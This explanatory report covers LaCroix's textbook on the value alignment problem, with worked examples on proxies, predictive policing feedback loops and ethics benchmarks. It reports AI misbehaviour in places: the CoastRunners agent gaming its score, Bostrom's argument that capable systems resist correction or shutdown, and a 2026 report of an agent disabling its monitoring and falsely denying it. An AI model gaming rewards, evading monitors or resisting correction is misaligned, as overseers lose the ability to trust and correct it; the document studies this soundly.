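# Travis LaCroix's "Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem": its argument, use and reception

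## The book and the problem it redefines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem: A Philosophical Introduction* is a 354-page textbook by Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University in England. Broadview Press published it on 9 May 2025. It addresses the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. LaCroix's main proposal is to redefine this problem as a class of problems that can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system. This definition includes biased predictions and opaque models, as well as the more familiar worry about a machine that pursues the wrong goal.

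LaCroix came to value alignment from the study of communication. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2020 doctorate from the University of California, Irvine, with a dissertation on complex signals, and several years at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, under the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. He then taught ethics and computer science at Dalhousie University in Canada, where he developed the course that led to the book, and moved to Durham in 2024.

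The publisher's table of contents lists four parts and an appendix. Part I, "Basic Concepts", has chapters on the history of AI, how present systems learn, and LaCroix's new definition of the problem. Part II has a chapter each on objectives, information and principals, which he treats as three "axes" of misalignment. Part III covers two existing research fields, AI safety (which includes work on accidents and on inputs designed to fool a model) and machine ethics (the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions). Part IV, "Mitigating Misalignment", covers measurement, language and the role of values in science, and ends with a short conclusion. The appendix is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

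### What a system optimises

Programmers do not write a rule for every case a machine-learning system will meet. They choose an objective function, a mathematical quantity that scores how well the system is doing, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve the score. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, a paper related to the book, illustrates this with image labelling. The data are pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an image and *y* its true label. The model, with parameters θ, produces a predicted label *ŷ*, and the objective function might be

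*p*(*ŷ* = *y* | *x*, θ),

the probability that the prediction matches the true label, given the image and the model.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and the model gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.7. A loss function turns the gap between that probability and 1 into a penalty. With squared error on that one label, the penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability, and at 0.9 the penalty falls to 0.01. After training on enough photographs, the model may label images very well.

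The procedure has lowered a penalty on a particular set of examples, but the true objective of the people who built the system was for it to label new images correctly. The objective function is a proxy for that objective, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can specify or measure directly. LaCroix adds in a footnote that the procedure approximates an approximation, since it optimises on the training examples in the hope that the result carries over to unseen ones. Even with a good proxy, the search for a better score in a complicated task can settle on a local optimum, a solution that scores better than any similar solution but is still far from what anyone wanted.

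The proxy and the true objective are close for image labels, but in other cases they can differ completely. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score. The agent went in circles, collecting a high score without ever finishing the race. LaCroix stresses that the proxy is the model's objective, so no amount of further training on the same score would have made the agent finish the race.

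### The standard definition and LaCroix's complaint

On the standard definition, the value alignment problem is the challenge of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, divides it into two questions. The technical question is how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it should. The normative question is which values or principles, if any, to encode.

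Gabriel doubts that engineers can settle the technical question now and load in the right values later. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind the CoastRunners agent, works by maximising a numerical reward over time. That suits a moral theory such as utilitarianism, in which the right act is also the one that maximises something. It suits theories of rights much less well, because a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do in total. The choice of method may therefore narrow the choice of values. Gabriel also points out that aligning an agent with "values" could mean having it follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, which diverge when someone asks for the wrong thing, as King Midas did.

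LaCroix thinks the definition, even with this division, leaves out what matters most. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a conference paper that restates the book's argument, he objects that the standard wording does not specify whose values a system should match. Calling part of the problem "normative" acknowledges that someone must choose values, but gives no way to choose them or to tell when misalignment is likely. LaCroix would rather ask under what conditions misalignment tends to arise than search for the correct values.

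LaCroix's criticism about whose values count seems too strong when applied to Gabriel, who raises that question on his first page and devotes a third of his article to fair ways of choosing principles among people who disagree. It applies better to the slogan itself and to much of the technical work done under it. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) concede in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion assumes one person with one agent. LaCroix's complaint about conditions is also stronger. Gabriel discusses bad proxies and mentions the difficulty of evaluating an agent more capable than its evaluators, but he offers no general account of when handing a task to a machine goes wrong. LaCroix turns to economics for one.

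### The principal-agent problem

Economists study a similar difficulty between people. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may not do what the principal would have wanted. Examples include employers and their employees, and citizens and the officials they elect. In *The Theory of Incentives I*, a standard treatment on which LaCroix draws, Laffont and Martimort (2001) trace this difficulty to private information and distinguish three kinds of information problem a principal can face.

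A car owner who takes worn brakes to a mechanic can run into all three problems. Before any work starts, the mechanic knows how skilled he is and the owner does not. Economists call this hidden knowledge, or adverse selection; LaCroix's example is a hiring committee that cannot see how good an applicant is. Once the car is in the garage, the owner cannot watch whether the mechanic fits new brake pads or just cleans the old ones. This is hidden action, or moral hazard. Insurers face it too, because their customers may take more risks once somebody else pays for the damage. After the work is done, owner and mechanic may both know that the job was poor, but no court could establish it. This is non-verifiability, and it makes a promise to refund bad work nearly worthless.

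The owner and the mechanic also want somewhat different things, but in the economic model this conflict of interest is not enough to cause the problem. Suppose a careful repair costs the mechanic £60 in time and parts, and a quick one costs him £20. If the owner can see everything and a court will enforce the deal, she offers £65 for a careful repair and nothing for a quick one. The mechanic gains £5 from careful work, loses £20 on quick work, and gains nothing by refusing the job, so he does careful work purely out of self-interest. If the owner can't tell the two repairs apart, she has to pay £65 either way, so the quick job earns him £45 and her brakes stay worn.

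Laffont and Martimort state the general result that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what she would have done herself. This rests on the generous assumptions that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a benevolent court stands ready to enforce the contract. LaCroix grants in the 2024 paper that the result can be proved in the model and that the model may not fit real dealings between people.

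LaCroix argues that conflict is not necessary either, using a guessing game he credits to the philosopher Aydin Mohseni. The principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both receive a payment if the guess is right. Their interests are identical, but the agent can still do something the principal would never have done in his place, because she knows the number and he does not.

This numerical example, which is not LaCroix's, shows how much the missing information matters. Suppose the number is equally likely to be any from 1 to 10.

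- With no communication, any guess is right one time in ten.
- If the principal can send one of *k* distinct messages, with *k* no greater than 10, the pair can succeed *k* times in ten.

To see why, suppose there are three messages. The two players agree beforehand that the first means 1, the second means 2, and the third means any other number, for which the agent always guesses 3. They win whenever the number is 1, 2 or 3. No other code does better, however much the players want to cooperate. The agent settles on one guess for each message, so three messages can produce at most three different guesses. With ten messages, they always win.

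The guessing game shows that delegation can fail between parties who want the same thing. It is less clear whether the game is a principal-agent problem in the economists' sense. Laffont and Martimort name conflicting objectives and decentralised information as the "two basic ingredients" of incentive theory. They assign cases with shared goals and decentralised information to the older theory of teams, in which questions of incentive do not arise. By that classification, the guessing game is a team problem. LaCroix uses "principal-agent problem" more broadly, for any delegation in which the agent's action may depart from what the principal wants. This suits his purpose, because he wants a definition under which an AI system with a flawless objective function could still fail the people who rely on it. But the broader use is his own extension of the theory, so economists' results about contracts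 do not automatically apply to it.

### Present systems or future ones

LaCroix starts from AI systems that already exist, whereas much of the alignment literature grew out of concern about machines that do not. In a review of the book, Rune Nyrup (2026), a philosopher of science at Aarhus University, writes that it presents value alignment as "one of the most pressing issues in AI ethics" without basing that judgement on superintelligence. LaCroix wants an account "grounded in the actual functioning of real-world systems". In an interview with Durham University, he also gave a political reason for the problem's urgency, which is that a small handful of very powerful actors develop and deploy these systems.

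The best argument for this order is that existing systems have already failed in ways people can document, so a diagnosis of misalignment can be checked against real cases and corrected, which is not possible for a hypothetical machine. The harms also fall on people now, and a field that treats alignment as a future problem may neglect them. LaCroix's 2024 paper goes further and calls superintelligence "fictional". It also offers some reassurance about control by comparing AI to children, who have human-level intelligence and values that may differ from their parents', and whom parents have only ever partly controlled. The comparison is limited because children share a biology and a language with their parents and are not far more intelligent than them, whereas LaCroix himself expects that a superintelligence would have very little in common with people.

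The opposing case, which Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made influential, starts from harm that cannot be undone. A system with almost any final goal will achieve it better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to resist correction. If it is also much more capable than the people trying to correct it, they will fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue this further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they claim that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. An unfair lending model does real damage, but people survive to replace it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive a loss of control to learn from it, so waiting for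 documented cases is the wrong policy.

But that asymmetry is not enough to establish their conclusion. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the thesis unproven and lists the unsettled questions it depends on: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives.

Even so, the pace of progress makes the word "fictional" hard to defend. AI Frontiers notes that systems which still struggled with basic reasoning in 2023 were drafting legal briefs and solving advanced mathematical problems by September 2025.

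This makes present and future systems look less distinct than either camp has tended to suggest, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence exists or that control will fail. LaCroix's own theory also suggests a less sharp distinction. His 2026 paper argues that alignment gets harder as systems become more general and reach more people, partly because larger models are harder for humans to interpret and check. If so, the most capable future systems would be the hardest cases of the problem he already studies.

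The two sides still disagree mostly about whether people will keep the ability to correct their mistakes. In a 2026 paper, LaCroix calls for institutions that keep auditing and correcting misalignment as it arises, which presupposes systems that people can correct. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this will hold for superhuman AI, and an appendix gives LaCroix little room to answer them. But the new definition does not depend on LaCroix's ranking of the dangers. Nyrup finds its treatment of proxies and badly specified objectives applicable to both existing and future technologies, so readers who fear future systems more can still use it.

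## How to find where a system is misaligned

In his 2026 paper, LaCroix defines the value alignment problem as one that arises when a human principal delegates a task to an AI agent. It can arise whenever at least one of two conditions holds:

- (a) the agent's objective function is misaligned with the true objective of the principal or principals;
- (b) an information asymmetry exists between principal and agent.

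Under LaCroix's definition, a problem "can arise" when the conditions are met, but it doesn't have to. Almost any delegation to a large neural network meets condition (b), because nobody fully understands how such a network reaches its outputs, yet many of these delegations turn out well. Nyrup observes that this is not a definition of alignment. It picks out a class of problems by the conditions that produce them, so people can use it to decide where to look for misalignment, but not to judge whether a particular system is acceptable.

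The three axes are more useful in practice. LaCroix ends the paper by turning them into questions to ask of any proposed system: what it optimises, who can understand and evaluate it, and whose interests determine whether it should exist. The principals axis has no condition of its own, but condition (a) covers it by using the plural, since no objective function can match the aims of people who want incompatible things.

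Delegating to a machine also differs from hiring a mechanic, who has his own interests. On LaCroix's account, an AI system has only the objective that people programmed, so a conflict arises only if they specify it badly. But nobody can specify a complicated objective completely. A bad objective function can therefore cause the problem by itself, unlike a conflict of interest in the economic model.

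LaCroix's recurring example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and police use the forecasts to decide where to patrol.

### What does the system optimise?

Misalignment on the objectives axis comes from the gap between a proxy and the true objective. LaCroix finds proxies at every stage of development, not only in the objective function. The task stands in for a real-world problem, and the training and test data stand in for the world in which people will use the system. The sign of this misalignment is a score that improves while the result people wanted does not. He says this axis corresponds roughly to what AI researchers call outer alignment, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines as making the training objective capture the programmers' intended goal.

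On a charitable reading, the true objective of predictive policing is to reduce crime by using officers efficiently. Developers cannot observe future crime, so they train the system to forecast it from past police records. That puts the system two steps away from the goal, because forecasting crime is not the same as reducing it, and police records contain only the crimes that police know about. LaCroix describes the records as arrest data, which measure police activity better than they measure crime.

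Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tried to measure how much police data differ from actual crime. No complete record of crime exists, so they built a synthetic population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California, and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each area used illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated around two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

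Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large American vendor, on the Oakland drug-crime records for every day of 2011. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its area. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, not race. It would still have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

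The study was a simulation, and it assumes that national survey rates hold in Oakland. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The study therefore shows what the method does with skewed records, but does not establish what happened to residents of any city that bought the software. Still, PredPol concedes the general point about proxies by leaving out drug crime on the grounds that the records may reflect enforcement.

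An example invented for this report shows how such records can keep a forecast wrong. Districts A and B each have 100 crimes a year. Police split their patrols 60/40 and make arrests in proportion, 30 in A and 20 in B. If they allocate the next year's patrols by share of arrests, A gets 60% again, and the split stays at 60/40 every year. If they move ten percentage points of patrols each year to the district with more arrests, the error grows.

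| Year | Patrols, A/B (%) | Arrests, A/B | Actual crimes, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 30/20 | 100/100 |
| 2 | 70/30 | 35/15 | 100/100 |
| 3 | 80/20 | 40/10 | 100/100 |
| 4 | 90/10 | 45/5 | 100/100 |

Every year, the forecast that A will have more arrests comes true and the total number of arrests stays at 50, so neither gives any warning.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved similar results for a model that includes chance. The model is an urn holding balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day, the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

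When the two crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols is random, and its probability distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. With six balls for A and four for B, A's long-run share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The process does not tend towards 50/50.

In the urn model, a small difference in crime between two districts produces a much larger difference in patrols. Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. If patrols were proportional to crime, the second district would get about 52% of the visits. In the model, its share eventually approaches 100%, because each discovery of crime there makes another visit, and so another discovery, more likely.

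Real police data also include crimes that residents report, which depend less on where officers go. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explained that the Oakland data were in fact police crime reports, and that the original article had simplified its description of them. Ensign and colleagues found that adding residents' reports to their model weakens the feedback but does not remove it.

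Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the crimes that officers discover in places they visit more often. If police go to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, the filter drops 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B. When crime rates are equal, the remaining records are in the proportion 0.9 × 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.9, so A and B contribute equally. In simulations where they filtered PredPol's inputs this way, its forecasts fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio. They warn that the remedy may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not reflect the true crime rates, and there is considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

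### Who can inspect and verify it?

The information axis concerns what principals cannot assess, verify or predict about a system. LaCroix takes the three information problems from economics and pairs each with a difficulty in AI:

- **Adverse selection:** before delegating a task, people cannot tell what a black-box model has learned or what it is capable of.
- **Moral hazard:** people cannot fully observe a system's internal operations or how it learns. LaCroix puts safe exploration here, which is the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without causing harm along the way.
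- **Non-verifiability:** people cannot confirm that an output met the objective. This corresponds to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems as their work outgrows human capacity to check it.

A system is misaligned on this axis when the people responsible for it have no evidence of their own that it is doing its job. This has often been true of predictive policing. The Markup (2021) reported that few independent, empirical reviews of the software existed because the companies had not publicly released their raw data. PredPol was more open than most and had published its algorithm in a peer-reviewed journal. But a resident who understood the formula would still not know which forecasts the police had received, or whether officers had come to her street because of one.

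The software can also make the police less accountable. Lum and Isaac point out that people could once reasonably expect a police chief to justify where officers went, but that the software shifts accountability to a machine that looks scientific and race-neutral.

LaCroix also places inner alignment on this axis, which is less convincing. The term comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who consider a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Developers choose the objective they train it on, but they cannot directly choose the one it pursues. Training selects models by their performance on the training data, and a model with a different objective may perform just as well there. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two objectives match.

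Missing information helps explain why developers might not notice a mismatch, but the mismatch is a gap between objectives and would remain even if they could read the model's objective perfectly. The gap also complicates LaCroix's claim that the proxy is the model's objective. Someone using his questions to examine inner alignment would do better to ask both what objective the model learned and how anyone could tell.

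Nyrup objects more broadly to the information axis. He accepts that people often lack relevant information about AI systems, but doubts that the comparison with economics goes much deeper. A mechanic knows his own skill and work, whereas an AI system may have no access to information about its own behaviour or abilities, and may not be able to use such information as a person would. Nyrup thinks that relying on the comparison risks treating the machine too much like a human.

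LaCroix wrote the 2026 paper before Nyrup's review came out on 10 June 2026, so it does not reply to him, but an answer can be drawn from it. LaCroix says an information asymmetry occurs when the principal lacks the knowledge to assess, verify or predict what the agent does. This requires the principal to be ignorant of something, but the machine need not know anything about itself. In the policing case, LaCroix also locates the asymmetries between developers, police and the people whose data the system uses, and these are ordinary differences in what people know.

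This answer justifies keeping the axis but not the wording of condition (b), which puts the asymmetry between principal and agent. PredPol's aftershock formula has no knowledge to withhold from the police, and nobody knows the true number of drug crimes in Oakland, so there is no asymmetry there either. The objection is weaker for newer systems that report on their own work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a monitoring tool and then falsely denied it, although this does not prove that the agent knew its denial was false. Condition (b) would be safer if it referred to relevant facts about the system that its principals do not know.

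### Whose interests decide?

LaCroix argues that "the values of humanity" cannot serve as a target for AI systems. The more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until only words such as "justice" and "welfare" are left. These are too general to turn into an objective function. On his principals axis, he asks about particular groups instead.

LaCroix uses "shareholders" to mean everyone who makes, deploys, regulates, uses or profits from a system, whether or not they own stock, and "stakeholders" to mean the people affected by its creation and deployment. The groups often overlap, but he expects the most serious misalignment where they do not. A typical sign is that a system's owners consider it a success while the people subject to it have good reason to object and no way to change it.

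If a crime forecast were accurate and everyone could inspect it, the police department and the vendor might be satisfied. But residents of a heavily patrolled district might want both fewer burglaries and fewer police stops. Lum and Isaac note that researchers have linked increased police scrutiny to worse mental and physical health. Better forecasts would not settle how to weigh burglaries against police stops.

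Even Ensign and colleagues' repaired model depends on a choice of this kind. The model is meant to give each district a share of police equal to its share of crime. They defend this target in a footnote by imagining a city with exactly enough officers to stop every crime. No real city is like that, and residents could reasonably prefer to put officers where they prevent the most serious harm.

Nyrup thinks the principals axis works well for some cases, such as privacy on online platforms, where users and owners delegate tasks to the same system but it serves their objectives very unequally. He objects when LaCroix's book extends the axis to people who never deal with the system. A child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips suffers a grave injustice, but she delegated nothing to anyone. Nyrup suggests that her complete exclusion from the delegation is a core part of the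 wrong.

The 2026 paper comes closest to an answer when it says that stakeholders include people indirectly affected by a system's creation, and that any affected individual may be a principal. By that definition, the child is a principal. But this answer requires stretching "principal" to cover someone who never asked the system to do anything. A better defence would be that other people delegated the task and chose the objective without considering her.

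That defence works for the residents of an over-policed district. They did not commission the forecasts either, but the forecasts determine how police treat them, and a different objective function would change that treatment. The defence does not work for the child, because a system with a perfect objective, open to inspection by everyone, could run on the same chips, made with material from the same mine, and so could a computer with no AI on it. Nyrup is right about harms like this one. The structural definition is useful for harms that depend on what the system does, but labour law and mining regulation are closer to the cause of the child's death.

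### Why a repair can make something else worse

LaCroix calls the three axes orthogonal, meaning that less misalignment on one does not guarantee less on the others. Crime forecasts, for example, could be accurate but secret, public but based on skewed records, or accurate and public but useful only to the police. Each has a different fault, so it is worth asking all three questions even after finding a problem with one.

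In practice, the faults reinforce each other. Skewed records produce skewed forecasts, officers following those forecasts collect more skewed records, and the residents most affected are the least able to get the records corrected. LaCroix says that the axes can be analysed separately but are not independent in the world. The book's table of contents lists sections on "Interaction Effects" in the chapters on information and principals.

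A problem does not always fit on a single axis, even in LaCroix's own work. In one passage of the 2026 paper, he treats biased arrest data as a proxy problem on the objectives axis, and in another he puts the initial bias in data collection on the information axis. Both descriptions are reasonable, since arrest records are a poor proxy for crime partly because officers do not see crime in places they do not visit. But the first suggests finding a better measure of crime, while the second suggests sending officers to look in other places. Ensign and colleagues note that if police chose districts at random each day, their data would converge on the correct answer when the districts have equal crime rates.

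Fixing one problem can also make another worse. LaCroix says that a better objective function may need complicated optimisation or large-scale data collection that makes the system harder to understand, and that including more stakeholders may make the objective harder to specify. In policing, for example, a developer might supplement police records with hospital data and household surveys. The forecasts would probably track crime better, but fewer people could check them, and the developer would hold more personal information about residents. If residents then asked the developer to count unnecessary police stops as a harm, someone would have to decide how many of those stops are acceptable to prevent one burglary.

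Even filtering the records has a drawback of this kind. Discarding 90% of the crimes that officers discover in a heavily patrolled district may correct the forecast, but it could be hard to explain to a resident who sees the police ignore most of those crimes when planning patrols.

### How much the name should cover

Nyrup fully accepts LaCroix's treatment of objectives, and thinks it valuable to show that many issues in AI ethics arise from delegating tasks to AI systems. He is less sure that all these issues should be called the value alignment problem, which seems to him to stretch the term too far from its ordinary meaning. He would keep the name for the objectives axis and treat it as one part of a broader class of delegation problems. He admits that this may be a quibble about terms, but thinks it matters in a book that objects to imprecise language.

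LaCroix comes closest to an answer when he places both of Gabriel's questions, the technical and the normative, mainly on the objectives axis. He argues that considering only that axis implies a system will be aligned once people have chosen the right values and specified them correctly. This is false if nobody can oversee the system, or if it serves one group at the expense of another.

That shows why the other two axes deserve attention, but not why all three need the same name. Ordinary usage seems to fall between the two positions. Most people would call a model misaligned if it had a good training objective but learned to pursue something else, and Nyrup's narrower label covers that case only if "objectives" includes the ones a model learns. A system that serves its owners but harms the public is also misaligned with the public. If a system does exactly what everyone wants but nobody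 can check it, it is opaque, and people may be right not to trust it. But calling it misaligned would treat a lack of evidence about its alignment as a failure of alignment.

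## How to judge whether a system is aligned enough

In his 2026 paper, LaCroix argues that nobody can measure how closely a system matches a complicated goal. He therefore replaces the question "Is the system aligned?" with three others: is it aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost? A crime forecast, for example, can suit a police department's aims well and local residents' aims badly, and it will suit neither perfectly.

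### Can anyone measure alignment?

A benchmark combines a set of test data with a metric for scoring a system's performance on it. LaCroix argues that to benchmark alignment on the objectives axis, people would have to write down the true objective in a form they could score. But they rely on a proxy because they can't do that. If they had a reliable metric for the gap between the proxy and the true objective, they could use it to design a better proxy. LaCroix concludes that measuring alignment is "impossible in principle" for sufficiently complex tasks, though it may be feasible for simple, well-specified ones.

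A little algebra shows where this argument is strongest. For any output *x*, let *U*(*x*) be its value under the true objective and *P*(*x*) its value under the proxy. The gap is

*G*(*x*) = *U*(*x*) − *P*(*x*).

Anyone who could calculate both *P* and *G* for every output could add them to get *U*, so measuring the gap completely is as hard as finding the true objective.

Partial measures avoid this difficulty. Suppose a panel reads 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and rejects 80 of them. The panel only has to recognise bad outputs, which it can do without a formula. Its verdicts give an estimated failure rate of 8%, with a margin of error of just under two percentage points. Nobody can tell from that average how the panel would judge the next output, so it doesn't supply the true objective. Developers could use the verdicts to improve the proxy, as LaCroix says, but the improved proxy could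 still be imperfect. Lum and Isaac measured a gap in a similar way in Oakland by comparing drug arrests with estimates of drug use from a health survey.

Panels and surveys are proxies too, as LaCroix could point out, and a developer who trains a system to please a panel may end up with outputs that fool the panel. But a second proxy with different faults can still expose the faults of the first. His argument rules out a complete measure of alignment with a complex goal, but it still allows for evidence that one system does better than another. It also applies only to the objectives axis, and other things are easy to check, such as whether an outside auditor can read a system's records.

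Comparisons are also hard when people want different things. Suppose a typical month has 10 burglaries and 40 needless police stops under forecast A, and 20 burglaries and 10 needless stops under forecast B. If a burglary is as bad as *w* needless stops, the total harm is 10*w* + 40 under A and 20*w* + 10 under B. The totals are equal when *w* = 3, so someone who thinks a burglary is as bad as five needless stops should prefer A, and someone who thinks it is as bad as two should prefer B, even though both accept the same figures.

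### How much evidence is enough?

LaCroix says that because measurement is incomplete, decisions to deploy a system must depend on inductive risk, the risk of acting on a wrong conclusion. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

Let *p* be the probability that a system is seriously misaligned, *H* the harm of deploying it if it is, and *B* the benefit if it isn't. Deployment does more good than harm on average when

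*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

A software vendor might judge that the harm would be four times the benefit, which gives a threshold of 20%. A resident who risks a wrongful arrest might judge that it would be 99 times the benefit, which gives a threshold of 1%. If both put *p* at 5%, the system is aligned enough for the vendor but not for the resident.

Evaluators could partly stay out of this dispute by reporting *p* and leaving the decision to others. They would still have to choose which failures to look for and which to count as serious.

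Ordinary benchmarks contain such choices too. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, give an example from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A model that improves accuracy by 0.5% after a month of computing ranks above one that improves it by 0.45% after a week, because the ranking doesn't take computing time into account.

### Why moral dilemmas make poor tests

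Some researchers have tried to test a machine's ethics by giving it moral dilemmas and scoring its choices. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that they misunderstand what dilemmas are for.

In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people say they would divert it. In another version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people say they would not. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion, partly because readers have fewer settled opinions about trolleys than about abortion. Philosophers compare such cases to find which feature changes people's intuitions. LaCroix says the proper conclusion is conditional: if you have these intuitions, this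 feature explains them.

The Moral Machine Experiment turned the trolley problem into an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers collected nearly 40 million responses, which tended to favour humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. One researcher said the purpose was purely descriptive, but LaCroix points out that three of the team soon proposed using the data to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote. If developers use the data as a benchmark, a car scores well by making the same choices as most players.

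LaCroix objects that such a score measures agreement with the players. Even if most people would sacrifice an older pedestrian to save a younger one, it does not follow that a car should. He also calls the method a category mistake, because dilemmas "have no right answer by design". This second objection is stronger than he needs, and he concedes in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as tests if people had established that some theory, such as utilitarianism, was correct. That concession implies that dilemmas could have right answers, but that nobody has established them.

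With Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, LaCroix extends the argument to every ethics benchmark. A benchmark needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare a model's answers with. Moral realists believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, but other philosophers deny this, and benchmark designers cannot assume that the realists are right. Even if they are, no test can cover every rare situation a machine may encounter, and a mistake in one could kill somebody.

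In the version published in 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a model might learn to classify acts as wrong even if there are no moral facts, just as a vision system can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures of unicorns are real. They say there may also be facts about social conventions, but researchers who benchmark ethics seem to be looking for moral facts.

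This reply is a reason not to call a high-scoring system "ethical", but it still allows more modest tests. For example, "This model agrees with 90% of this panel's verdicts on these cases" is true or false whatever the nature of morality. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves recommend claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". Such a result has some value, although rare situations limit how far anyone can generalise from it, as they do with a driving test.

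Even a modest test has to be a good one. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin examined one of the most cited ethics benchmarks for language models. They checked pairs from the part that asks which of two situations is more pleasant, and disagreed with the official answer for 19% of them.

Even a test of consistency needs some correct answers, because someone has to decide which dilemmas are morally similar. *CORDA* (2026) is designed to test whether models apply moral rules consistently across dilemmas with a similar moral structure. Its 90 written dilemmas include a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five and an overcrowded lifeboat. A utilitarian may see no relevant difference between the switch and the footbridge, since one person dies and five live in both, while a Kantian sees a crucial one, because pushing the stranger uses him as a means. A model that treats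 the two cases differently would therefore be inconsistent on the utilitarian view but correct on the Kantian one.

### Does alignment require language?

If people cannot write down everything they want, they may still be able to explain it as they go. In his 2024 paper, LaCroix claims that linguistic communication is necessary for "robust value alignment", by which he means alignment between agents with complex aims in complex environments. His main argument runs as follows:

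1. The value alignment problem is a type of principal-agent problem.
2. Principal-agent problems are fundamentally about information, not conflicting values.
3. Solving or reducing an alignment problem therefore requires a way to transfer information.
4. The more complex the missing information is, the richer the means of transferring it must be.
5. Language is uniquely rich, because speakers can combine words to be as specific as they like.
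6. Robust alignment therefore requires language.

Thirty yes-or-no preferences can occur in more than a billion combinations (2³⁰). Nobody could learn a separate signal for each combination, but a speaker can describe any of them with a few dozen words. Programming languages also build complex expressions from simple parts, so the ability to combine words does not by itself show that natural language is needed.

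In a second argument that bears on this gap, LaCroix says that objectives need the same flexibility as learned behaviour, and that language can provide it. Early AI systems followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, and they failed partly because much human knowledge is hard to state as formal rules. Machine learning made behaviour more flexible, but programmers still fix the objective function in advance.

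One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches people act and infers their goals. LaCroix objects that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise, fear lifts or hope to save electricity, and asking her is quicker than watching her. The method also assumes that people pursue their goals in the best way, which is often false. These objections give good reason to think language is very useful for alignment, but they don't show that it is necessary. LaCroix himself says his arguments support at least the weaker claim that language is "highly valuable" for alignment.

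The most doubtful premise is that alignment problems are fundamentally about information. The 2024 paper calls information asymmetries "necessary and sufficient" for generating these problems. But under the structural definition in the same paper, a bad objective function can cause one by itself, as LaCroix states outright in his 2026 paper.

Some bad objective functions can be treated as failures to transfer information. The researchers who trained the CoastRunners agent knew they wanted it to finish the race, but their scoring rule did not convey that. LaCroix could defend the premise by treating every bad objective this way, but then the objectives axis would become part of the information axis, and he needs them to be separate. The defense also fails when people don't know what they want. Residents who have never decided how many police stops are worth one fewer burglary have no answer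 to communicate, in language or otherwise.

Even if LaCroix is right that a system without language cannot be robustly aligned, having language does not guarantee alignment. LaCroix notes that people share a language and still often fail to align their values. A chatbot's fluency therefore does not show that it is aligned. The claim also does not imply that language models cannot be aligned, unless they lack the kind of language it requires.

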